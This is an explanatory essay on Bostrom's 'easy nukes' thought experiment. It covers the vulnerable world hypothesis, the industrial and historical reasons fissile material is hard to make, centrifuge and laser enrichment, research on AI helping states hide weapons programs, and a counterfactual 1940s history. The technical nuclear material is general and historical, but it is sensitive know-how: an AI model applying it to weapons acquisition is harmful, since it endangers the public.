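# The "easy nukes" thought experiment and why no defense answers it

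## What is the "easy nukes" thought experiment?

"Easy nukes" is a thought experiment about a world in which one person can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 article in *Global Policy*, to ask how a civilization like ours would fare if ordinary people could destroy cities. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of fissile material, which can sustain a bomb's chain reaction and is chiefly highly enriched uranium or plutonium. This material is hard and expensive to produce, and as far as anyone knows, only states have ever owned a bomb. Bostrom removes the need for fissile material and leaves the rest of the world unchanged.

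His story begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the great nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of atoms as "moonshine". Szilard went for a walk and thought about it. According to Istvan Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*, the answer came to him while he waited at the traffic lights at Russell Square. (The BBC's *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb* says Szilard told the story twice, with small differences of detail.) He saw that if a neutron strikes an atom and releases two more neutrons, and each of those does the same, the number of neutrons doubles at each step and the energy released grows with it. This nuclear chain reaction is the basis of both reactors and bombs.

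In Bostrom's version, Szilard also sees that some glass, some metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb if someone arranges them in "a particular configuration". Bostrom then describes the attempts to keep this secret, the bans, and the loss of many cities, and concludes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard."

Known physics rules out the glass-and-battery bomb, but Bostrom's point is that nobody could have known that beforehand. He made the same point in a 2019 TED interview, *How civilization could destroy itself*, using the example of sand baked in a microwave oven. His interviewer, Chris Anderson, objected that if nuclear explosions were that easy to cause, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life to evolve. Bostrom answered that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but don't happen by chance.

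The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives a fuller version of that answer in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Even over billions of years, random processes produce only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, but someone who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones. This seems right, and it shows why the "particular configuration" matters. Lightning has struck buildings full of glass and metal for centuries. If any current through any metal near any glass set off a nuclear explosion, people would have found out long before 1933. The example is therefore coherent, but this gives no reason to think that an easy way to make a nuclear bomb exists in our universe.

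### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares human invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray. Nuclear weapons turned out to be a gray ball. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy. People can't see a ball's color before drawing it or put it back afterward. Easy nukes illustrates both problems, because physicists in 1933 could not tell whether a bomb would require an industrial plant or a battery, and they could not have unlearned the method if it had required only a battery.

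Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude model. He suggests improving it with balls whose texture gives a clue to their color, and with elastic bands that tie some balls together. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković accepts that the urn may suit philosophical thought experiments but doubts it as a model of the real world, because engineers build each technology step by step from neighboring ones. One could therefore map possible technologies in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. This is a serious proposal for technologies nobody has developed yet, but it has less bearing on easy nukes, where the trouble starts after the ball has been drawn.

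The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, the claim that the urn holds at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, continued technological development will at some point give humanity capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has gone far enough in leaving what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That is his name for a world order like the present one, and he defines it by three features:

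- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even a crime that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states, least of all where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. The world contains a great many actors with the usual human spread of motives. Many of them care a good deal about money, power, status or comfort, and a few would cause mass destruction even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

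Bostrom's term "semi-anarchic" covers well-run states as well as failed ones. Every functioning state forbids murder and tries to prevent it, but some people still commit it. A society can survive this because most murderers kill one person or a few. The same number of murderers would do far more harm if each could destroy a city.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today (in the TED interview he put it at a billion). As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. He compares the economic threshold with the Great Depression, when world GDP fell by at most about 15 per cent and recovered most of the loss before the end of the decade.

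This threshold is very high but well short of extinction. Bostrom sets it there because he wants to know whether staying in the semi-anarchic default condition could turn out badly enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. A person who distrusts government surveillance might accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region, even if the species were not at risk. Destroying one city, even a very large one, would kill far fewer than 1.2 billion people, so the argument from easy nukes depends on the destruction of single cities adding up to that total.

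### Ease against destructiveness

Easy nukes is Bostrom's standard example of a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual would very probably use it to devastate civilization. His other types involve either incentives that would tempt normal governments or consumers, or a hidden danger that nobody intended to release. A Type-1 vulnerability remains dangerous even if nearly everyone would hate the idea of blowing up a city, as long as enough of the exceptions have the means.

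The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it needs to be to create a civilizational vulnerability. Bostrom illustrates this with two variants of his example. In "very easy nukes", any halfwit can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and he has no doubt that this would be a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). He thinks this might not quite qualify because most cities would probably survive, although the threat from a well-funded terrorist organization, such as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or Al-Qaeda in 2001, would grow substantially.

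Bostrom gives no formula, but his comparison roughly amounts to multiplying the number of people able to make the weapon by the share of them willing to use it, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage per success. The moderately easy bomb is worse for the attacker on all four counts. Fewer people have the skills. An attacker must find four others who also want to destroy a city and will work on the bomb for a year, and any of them may lose heart or talk. The police have that year to notice. The result is a single heavy bomb with a fraction of the power of a thermonuclear one. If the damage per success were high enough, five people working for a year would still be enough, as in Bostrom's variant with a biological agent.

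The case that matters most lies between these two. In it, an average individual can easily make a hydrogen bomb big enough to destroy a metropolis. Bostrom thinks a lone villain would be unlikely to bring down civilization this way, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be a formidable job for one person, even if the bombs were easy to make. But he argues that nobody would need to do it alone, because hundreds of people would each destroy at least one city. Their motives would include ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusions, and curiosity about what would happen.

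Bostrom stresses that these people need not coordinate. A plot with hundreds of members would be hard to organize and fairly easy to infiltrate. But if hundreds of people each decide alone, the authorities have no organization to infiltrate and no leader to arrest, and stopping one bomber does not stop the next.

Bostrom writes that it "almost follows from the law of large numbers" that hundreds of people would use the bomb. The law turns a chance per person into a fairly predictable head count: if each of a billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something, about a thousand will do it. The conclusion only "almost" follows because the law doesn't determine what the chance is. If only one person in ten billion would use the bomb, the expected number of users on Earth would be below one, and easy nukes would be a much smaller threat. So the argument also assumes that a randomly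 chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of using it. Bostrom draws a comparison with malicious hackers, who already attack cities' computer systems for money, politics or curiosity, but he concedes that far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon.

The chance is not fixed either. Ćirković warns that people enter and leave the apocalyptic residual, and he argues that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant part of it. Bostrom expects the first attack to increase its numbers, because everyone would then know that a person can carry out such a bombing.

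The 2019 version of the thought experiment involves hundreds of independent users. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for *Aeon*, Bostrom and van der Merwe instead write that in many easy-nukes scenarios a lone individual could devastate civilization. That would fit a biological weapon that spreads by itself but not a bomb that destroys one city at a time, so the 2019 version is more careful.

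### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to feel at all confident that it is false. Nielsen approves of this, because a question can be worth asking before anyone can answer it. He treats easy nukes as an "intuition pump", a story that makes an abstract possibility vivid. He also proposes a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis. Under this "Friendly World Hypothesis", humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition.

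The hypothesis predicts devastation only if civilization stays in the semi-anarchic default condition, which people could in principle leave in time, so it does not imply that civilization is doomed. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom thinks leaving would require extremely effective preventive policing, and he describes a system of total surveillance in enough detail that a reader could mistake the description for advocacy. But he concludes only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He declines to judge whether it outweighs the danger of despotism and the other reasons against such measures. In the TED interview, he made a point of mentioning "huge downsides" and "massive risks".

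The economist Robin Hanson objected in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which responded to a draft of the paper. He pointed out that someone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look for unfamiliar harms as well. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor guide to policy. Both are good reasons to be slow in drawing policy from the example, but neither addresses the physical question of whether anything could protect a city from the bomb.

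### Defense and the other remedies

In Bostrom's terms, the easy nukes vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the easy method. It closes if technology collapses so far that nobody can make the bombs any more, or if some later invention makes it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. If no protective technology is possible and no collapse occurs, the world becomes permanently vulnerable. Bostrom says in parentheses that such technology may not be possible in this case ("the case of nuclear weapons it may not be"), but he does not argue for this. The following sections examine whether it is possible.

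If defenses let cities survive a nuclear explosion more or less intact, it would hardly matter who owned a bomb. The semi-anarchic default condition could continue, because no one would have to govern the bombers. Defense here means measures that limit the damage of an explosion, such as shelters and strengthened buildings, or that stop a finished weapon in flight, such as missile interceptors. It does not include control over who can make a bomb or where they can put it.

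Restriction means keeping the knowledge, materials or equipment for a weapon out of people's reach. Preventive policing means finding and stopping people before they carry out an attack, including by finding hidden bombs. A radiation detector at a city checkpoint is a policing tool because it can help guards find a bomb but doesn't weaken the explosion of one they miss. Bostrom also considers deterrence and attempts to change people's motives. He expects little from either against a Type-1 vulnerability, since the apocalyptic residual includes people whom no punishment would deter, and persuasion would have to win over almost everyone in it.

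Dispersal means spreading people and industry out so that each explosion destroys less. Bostrom does not include it in his list of countermeasures, although people in his story do flee the cities. It could count as defense, since it reduces the damage per bomb. But unlike shelters and interceptors, which are meant to save the city, dispersal saves people by abandoning it.

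## Why are real nuclear weapons hard to make, and how near is an easier route?

Most of the difficulty of making a nuclear bomb lies in getting the fissile material, so Bostrom's story has to remove only that obstacle. When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the lighter of the two main forms (isotopes) of uranium, the nucleus releases energy and an average of 2.6 new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape through the surface of the metal before they hit anything. In a small lump, most of them escape and the reaction dies out. A bigger lump has more uranium for each square centimeter of surface, so a larger share of the neutrons hit a nucleus before they can escape. The critical mass is the amount at which each fission causes, on average, exactly one more. In anything larger, the reaction grows very fast, because a neutron takes only about ten billionths of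 a second to cause the next fission.

*Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, a 2017 article by the physicist Cameron Reed, gives the critical mass of uranium-235 as 52 kilograms. Plutonium bombs need less material, and the one that destroyed Nagasaki held about 6 kilograms. Physicists did not know these numbers in advance. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at about a pound. Three years later Robert Serber, whose lectures to new arrivals at the wartime Los Alamos laboratory are the subject of Reed's article, calculated 200 kilograms, more than 400 times as much. Even after the discovery of fission, leading physicists could not confidently say how much material a bomb would take. This supports Bostrom's claim that nobody could see the color of the ball beforehand.

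Natural uranium will not explode in any quantity. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which slows and absorbs fast neutrons without splitting, and only 0.72 per cent is uranium-235. Ordinary chemistry barely distinguishes the two isotopes, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their masses, which differ by little more than 1 per cent, and repeat the process many times. The alternative is plutonium, which engineers make by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons in a reactor and then extract from the radioactive fuel. Both routes need heavy industry. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told President Roosevelt in 1942 that bombs could probably be ready in time to affect the war, but only with enormous factories.

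### The price of material and the price of design

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first nuclear bombs, spent far more on making the nuclear material than on designing and assembling the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists spending by site up to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington state, which made plutonium, cost $390 million. Together they account for about 84 per cent of the $1.89 billion total. Los Alamos, where physicists designed and assembled the bombs, cost $74 million, or about 4 per cent.

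Oak Ridge cost so much partly because the government was in a hurry. It built three plants there, each separating uranium in a different way, and with more time it might have built only one. But even the cheaper of the two big plants cost more than six times as much as Los Alamos.

Los Alamos also had a remarkable concentration of talent, so its low cost doesn't prove that design is easy. Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory in California, tested how hard design is in the 1960s, in what it called the Nth Country Experiment. The National Security Archive (2025) has posted the surviving papers. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the open literature and the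 laboratory's computers and technical services, as long as everything was unclassified. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody's reaction could give them a hint.

The work took three years instead of the one Livermore had planned. The physicists chose the harder of the two known kinds of bomb, partly because they found it more interesting. After a "hypothetical test" on paper in 1967, they toured government agencies to brief officials. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited their report, told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

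Much of the report is blacked out, so the public cannot establish whether the design would have worked, as the Nuclear Museum cautions, though a State Department memo of the time also described it as workable. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also built nothing, and Frank thought the skills needed to make such a device were much harder to pass on than blueprints.

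Even so, the design took only about three person-years, while the report estimated that the plant to supply its plutonium would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. It called this "the major expense" of the weapon. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that secrecy about design was not what kept bombs scarce, even in 1967. It is weaker evidence about hydrogen bombs, which Bostrom's most important case requires, because the physicists wrote that they could see no way to design a credible one without a test explosion.

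### Energy is cheap

Nielsen calculates that the energy in a weapon able to flatten a city is cheap. A kiloton is a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules and costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale. Anyone who could turn electricity into explosive energy without loss would therefore pay around $50,000 per kiloton.

Real weapons can be cheaper still. Nielsen uses a published estimate for the American B83 bomb, which yields up to 1.2 megatons, to calculate a cost of about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. This includes development but not the cost of keeping the bomb in service. The bomb can cost less than the electricity because the energy is already in the nuclei and the bomb only has to release it.

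The same goes for the battery in Bostrom's story, which would only have to start the explosion, not power it. Conservation of energy doesn't rule out his other ingredients either. Glass is mostly silicon and oxygen, and massive stars get energy by fusing both into heavier elements. On Earth, the electrical repulsion between nuclei prevents this, and only extreme temperatures and pressures overcome it.

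Nielsen also points out how absurd it would have sounded that two lumps of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city if brought together quickly enough. Admiral William Leahy, the American military chief of staff, had taught physics and chemistry and still predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen compares easy nukes with ice-nine, a fictional form of ice that freezes any water it touches. He again argues that deliberate search can find what chance misses, so ice-nine could be possible even though it has not already formed and killed everyone. He does not think this makes either ice-nine or easy nukes likely.

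### Uranium-235 and luck

The scarcity of uranium-235 is something of an accident of timing, because it decays much faster than uranium-238. Uranium-235 loses half its atoms every 705 million years, while uranium-238 takes about 4.47 billion years. One can calculate the mixture at an earlier date by doubling the amount of each isotope for every half-life that has passed since. The table starts from 100 units of uranium today.

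| Time | Uranium-235 | Uranium-238 | Share of uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.72 | 99.28 | 0.7% |
| 2 billion years ago | 5.1 | 135 | 3.7% |
| 4.5 billion years ago, when Earth formed | 60 | 199 | 23% |

Two billion years ago, natural uranium was about as rich in uranium-235 as the fuel in most of today's power reactors. At Oklo, in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeped into a rich uranium deposit and slowed the neutrons, which made them much better at splitting uranium-235. A natural chain reaction ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years. Chance had produced a nuclear reactor, but nobody has found a place where it produced a bomb, as Nielsen's argument about search would suggest, because a bomb requires a far more particular arrangement than wet ore.

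When the Earth formed, 23 per cent of its uranium was uranium-235. If uranium-235 decayed as slowly as uranium-238, the uranium in ore today would still have that proportion. Regulators class uranium as highly enriched from 20 per cent upward. Weapons typically use about 90 per cent, but most of the work of enrichment goes into the early stages, when the plant has the most unwanted uranium-238 to remove. With 23 per cent ore, a country that wanted a bomb could have skipped most of the enrichment work done at Oak Ridge.

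It is debatable how much of this was luck. Life on Earth took billions of years to produce anyone who could build a bomb, and uranium-235 was decaying all that time, so it is not very surprising that little was left when physicists arrived. But the timing was not guaranteed. On a planet that began with the same mixture and where evolution ran twice as fast, physicists would have found uranium containing 4 to 5 per cent uranium-235. They could have run simple reactors on it without enriching it, and made plutonium in them.

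Nielsen says he once thought that whether "recipes for ruin", his term for simple and immensely destructive techniques, exist depended only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He came to think that it also depends on contingent facts about the world, such as the immune systems that a pathogen meets. The age of the planet's uranium seems to be another such fact. It gives Bostrom's remark about luck a limited physical basis. Even with ore at 23 per cent, a bomb-maker would have needed a mine, a chemical works and a good deal of skill, far more than the glass and battery in the thought experiment.

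### Centrifuges

Engineers have made uranium much easier to enrich. The gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound so fast that the heavier molecules drift outward, leaving gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. Many centrifuges in series repeat the step. Wald writes in *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* that centrifuges use more than 90 per cent less electricity than gaseous diffusion, a method that dates from the Manhattan Project.

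The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s has already put enrichment within the technical ability of developing countries. During the Second World War, enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. He thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014. After inflation, that is roughly a thousandth of what Oak Ridge cost, but Oak Ridge was a first attempt in wartime, and the $20 million would not pay for a bomb or replace the years needed to learn to make the centrifuges work.

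MIT News reports that Kemp also found that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programs. The United States and its partners had also kept centrifuge technology secret since 1960, but the engineer A. Q. Khan stole it, and it spread to Pakistan and later Iran, according to the National Security Archive.

Time's *Atoms at Retail*, an article from around 1960, reported a warning from Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee that better centrifuges had made bomb material attainable for many countries. In 1963 President Kennedy said there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. If Kemp is right about the technology, the 1960 warning was roughly right about how many countries could make a bomb, but most of them have decided not to, or other countries have persuaded or forced them not to.

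### Laser enrichment

The next step may be lasers. The two isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, so a precisely tuned laser can excite molecules containing one isotope more than those containing the other, and equipment can then separate them. In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom advises researchers and funders to avoid work on laser isotope separation if they don't want to make the world more dangerous.

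For a long time, laser enrichment seemed unlikely to spread even if no one intervened. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that an American company gave up on the US program in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. An Australian process called SILEX survived. Its licensee, Global Laser Enrichment, obtained a US license in 2012 for a plant in North Carolina but never built it because the uranium market was weak.

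World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has now licensed the company to build and run a SILEX plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The plant would recover usable uranium from old stockpiles of depleted material and could enrich it to at most 8 per cent, far below weapons grade. The company has started preparing the site but has not made its final investment decision, so there is still no commercial laser enrichment anywhere. A second firm plans to invest $1.38 billion in a laser plant at Oak Ridge, according to the American Nuclear Society's *LIS Technologies to invest $1.38B in Oak Ridge*.

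Physicists have argued about the dangers of laser enrichment for well over a decade. In 2010 the American Physical Society (APS) petitioned the NRC to require every applicant for an enrichment license to assess the risk that its plant would help spread nuclear weapons. Robert Rosner, a former director of Argonne National Laboratory, told APS that a laser plant would be easy to conceal, whereas older methods use so much energy that they are easy to detect. The NRC refused the petition. It replied in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) that a company has no access to the intelligence needed for a meaningful assessment, and that the government had already made one before SILEX entered the country from Australia. These are reasonable points about who should judge the risk, but they don't establish how large it is.

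Wallace (2016), in *SILEX laser uranium enrichment technology may create new nuclear-proliferation risks*, reports a study by Ryan Snyder, who concluded that the proliferation concerns about laser enrichment match or exceed those about centrifuges. *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cites a 2016 estimate that a laser plant making enough material for at least one bomb a year could be smaller than a basketball court. It adds that commercial centrifuge plants often cover tens of thousands of square meters.

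This contrast overstates the change. A government hiding a weapons program would build something like Kemp's centrifuge plant, which already fits in a cafeteria, rather than a commercial one. The stronger worry is that purchases for a laser program would be harder to spot. In *SILEX*, the Washington think tank CSIS notes that centrifuges depend on special materials that exporters watch closely, while lasers and precision optics have many innocent buyers. It adds that inspectors have long experience recognizing centrifuge plants but much less basis for recognizing laser plants. CSIS and NTI both think the danger comes mainly from states. NTI expects that a covert laser program would still be technically demanding and need rare expertise, and CSIS calls the barriers for non-state groups "prohibitive".

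### Artificial intelligence and hidden programs

Expertise is the part of the barrier that artificial intelligence might lower. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and hide the work. They model a race between the ability to evade detection, P, and the ability to detect, D. Their "Relative Advantage Index" is the gap between the two over time, RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t). They start P at 20 and D at 50, so detection begins 30 points ahead. P then grows along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first, because companies improve general-purpose AI for commercial reasons. D rises in steps because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991.

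If P grows fast enough, the gap closes and the hidden program gains the advantage. But Allison and Herzog based the starting values on general opinion, not measurements, and they say the index is a way of organizing the problem, not a prediction, so the curve shouldn't be used to estimate when this will happen. They also cite a skeptic, Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programs, as they have before. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is different because it is everywhere and many people already know how to use it.

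The Nth Country Experiment gives another reason for caution. Three young physicists produced a credible design from library sources in the 1960s, so AI help with design mostly eases the step that was already easiest. Allison and Herzog also expect AI to help with producing fissile material, which would matter more. Even with that help, somebody would still have to obtain the uranium, build the machines and keep them running without anyone noticing.

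AI could also make it cheaper to search for something entirely new. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos describe "scientific strip-mining". They estimate that a team of human experts might need a million dollars to produce one promising long-shot idea for breaking codes, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for a few hundred dollars. This is Nielsen's directed search at a much lower price. In November 2025 they judged that AI did not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a society's survival, but added that this might reflect only the current state of the technology. AI has advanced a great deal since then. However, their method works best where answers are easy to check, as they are for algorithms. A supposed new way to set off a nuclear explosion would be hard to check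 without doing the experiment, unless the physics were understood well enough for a simulation to settle it.

### States and individuals

Bostrom's "moderately easy" bomb takes five semi-skilled people a year. Kemp's centrifuge plant requires a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, and once running it takes a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb. The headcounts are uncomfortably close, within about a factor of ten, but Kemp's people are specialists who need millions of dollars and a supply of uranium, and after that year they still have to build the weapon. An ordinary person is hardly any closer to making a bomb than in 1945, though lasers might make the plant harder to detect and AI might replace some of the specialists.

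These developments make bombs easier for states to build, which is a different danger from easy nukes. Other countries can sanction a state and inspect or attack its territory, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025. There are also fewer than two hundred states, so even if all of them could build a bomb, there would be far fewer potential users than if billions of people could.

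To come close to Bostrom's case, someone would have to remove the need for fissile material. A pure-fusion weapon would do this, because it would ignite fusion without the fission explosion that today's hydrogen bombs use. Allison and Herzog mention such a weapon as a breakthrough that AI might bring to nuclear-armed states. As far as anyone knows, no country has built one, and the first success would probably come from a large weapons laboratory. A pure-fusion weapon would still be more alarming than a better centrifuge, because controls on uranium and plutonium would not stop anyone who learned to copy it.

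## What would have happened if easy bombs had been discovered around 1945?

Bostrom imagines what would have happened if nuclear bombs had been easy to make. Szilard tries to keep his discovery secret, the American government bans nuclear physics, the secret leaks, and cities start to blow up. The authorities confiscate glass and batteries, people flee the cities, and the survivors end up under a brutal police order or in a nuclear civil war. This scenario can't be tested directly, but between 1939 and 1949 scientists and governments dealt with a bomb that was much harder to make, in otherwise similar conditions, and what they did is evidence about each step.

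### Secrecy and the ban on physics

If Bostrom's Szilard asks other physicists to stop publishing and won't say why, few will listen, but if he explains, he spreads the secret. Bostrom assumes that others would soon have the same idea anyway, and the events of 1939 support him. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the discovery of fission in January, and within weeks physicists in Copenhagen, New York and Washington had confirmed it. In *Nuclear Fission*, a study of how people reacted that year, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens found that the discovery came as a surprise and prompted relatively little moral introspection. The real Szilard did ask colleagues to hold back their results, but a group in Paris published anyway.

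In the story, as in reality, Szilard and Einstein then write to President Roosevelt. Bostrom supposes that Roosevelt somehow gets a ban on nuclear physics past Congress and the Supreme Court, although he can't publicly explain its purpose. The universities close their physics departments, and research continues only in guarded government laboratories.

This is the least realistic step. The real letter reached Roosevelt in October 1939 and led to a committee and $6,000 for experiments. When the government later took the bomb seriously, it built one. No government in that decade responded to the prospect of a bomb by stopping physics. The Soviet Union did ban genetics in August 1948. Many biologists lost their jobs, but the ban did not stop geneticists abroad, and Soviet officials apparently dropped a similar campaign against modern physics because the bomb project needed the physicists.

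Easy nukes would have made building bombs even more tempting, since a government could have had an arsenal without paying for a plant like Oak Ridge. Bostrom exempts government laboratories from his ban but says almost nothing about what the government would do with the bombs. In the 1940s the US government would probably have used them, as it used the atomic bombs it had.

### Leaks

Bostrom expects the secret to get out in several ways at once. Physicists shut out of their field would try to guess what the danger was, and some who guessed right would share the answer to impress colleagues. An opponent of the ban might publish it on principle. Employees would talk, spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it independently.

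Most of this happened in the 1940s. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. In March 1944 the magazine *Astounding Science Fiction* printed a story by Cleve Cartmill about a uranium-235 bomb. American counterintelligence agents investigated and learned that Cartmill and his editor had worked from prewar publications. Later that year Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, offered what he knew to the Soviet Union because he feared an American monopoly.

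Bostrom explains why secrets shared by many people tend to leak. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of revealing the secret in a given year, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, this is 63 per cent for a thousand people and more than 99 per cent for five thousand. Real people do not act independently, and good security lowers *p*, but Los Alamos had a few thousand employees at the end of the war, and at least three of them were Soviet spies.

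The Manhattan Project also provides some evidence against Bostrom, since it employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and the general public did not hear of it until Hiroshima. Spies did tell a government, but it had its own reasons to keep quiet. However, most of the workers ran one machine or made one part without knowing what it was for, so they had nothing to give away. The secret of the glass-and-battery bomb would fit on a postcard, so no one could divide it among workers in this way.

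A leak would also have done more harm. Bostrom, following the historian David Holloway, writes that the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the war with the help of spies, and would have needed only another year or two without them. Even with stolen designs, Soviet engineers spent most of those four years building reactors and a plutonium industry, whereas someone who stole the easy method could have used it the same day.

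### The first explosions

Bostrom blames the loss of the first cities on deliberate attackers, with motives from extortion to curiosity. He may underrate the danger from scientists who doubted the bomb would work and tested it. In January 1939, physicists who heard about fission hurried to their laboratories to reproduce it. Anyone who did the same with the glass and the battery would have destroyed the laboratory and the city around it. Calculation would not have shown beforehand whether the bomb worked, since even the early estimates of the critical mass were wildly uncertain. So the first city destroyed might well have been a university town, and the person responsible might have expected nothing to happen.

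Some people in the 1940s planted bombs among strangers for private reasons. George Metesky, who blamed the electricity company Consolidated Edison for an injury at work, left his first bomb at one of its buildings in New York in 1940. He planted more than thirty, and the police did not catch him until 1957. In September 1949 Albert Guay, a jeweler in Quebec, had a bomb put aboard an airliner to kill his wife for the insurance money. It killed her and 22 other people. Neither man tried to kill thousands, so these cases show that such motives existed but not that they would have led anyone to destroy a city.

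Political groups also had bombs. In July 1946 the Irgun, a Zionist underground group, killed 91 people with explosives hidden in milk churns in the King David Hotel in Jerusalem, where the British administration had its headquarters. But the Irgun wanted Jerusalem for a Jewish state, so it would have been very unlikely to destroy the city. A movement trying to win territory has a reason not to destroy it, which a man with a grudge against the electricity company might not have.

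### Confiscation and flight

Bostrom thinks that after a few nuclear explosions, governments would find the will to control the ingredients. They could not get rid of metal, but they could ban glassmaking, seize windowpanes and collect batteries. His assumption about political will seems sound, since the American government stopped the production of civilian cars in 1942 for the rest of the war and few people resisted.

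Collecting everything would be much harder. In May 1943 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered the Dutch to hand in their radios. The occupiers were brutal and a radio is easy to recognize, yet many people hid their sets or built new ones. Batteries are smaller than radios, and a schoolchild can make a weak one out of two metals and some vinegar. The Germans could tolerate some hidden radios, but in Bostrom's world a single hidden battery might be enough to destroy a city.

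People would certainly flee the cities. About a million left Hamburg after the firestorm raids of July 1943, and more than 8 million had left Japan's cities by the end of the war. Most of them went home once the bombing stopped, but in Bostrom's scenario it never stops for good, because there is no enemy who could surrender.

In Bostrom's scenario, fallout also ruins many places. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki left little fallout because they exploded about half a kilometer up. A bomb hidden in a cellar or a harbor would leave more, because it would throw up soil or water and make it radioactive. Dr. Warren, who was in charge of safety at the 1946 American tests at Bikini Atoll, later described a radioactive mist moving over a city in Time's *Atomic Age Lesson*. He said people would have to leave at once, and "you couldn't clean the area."

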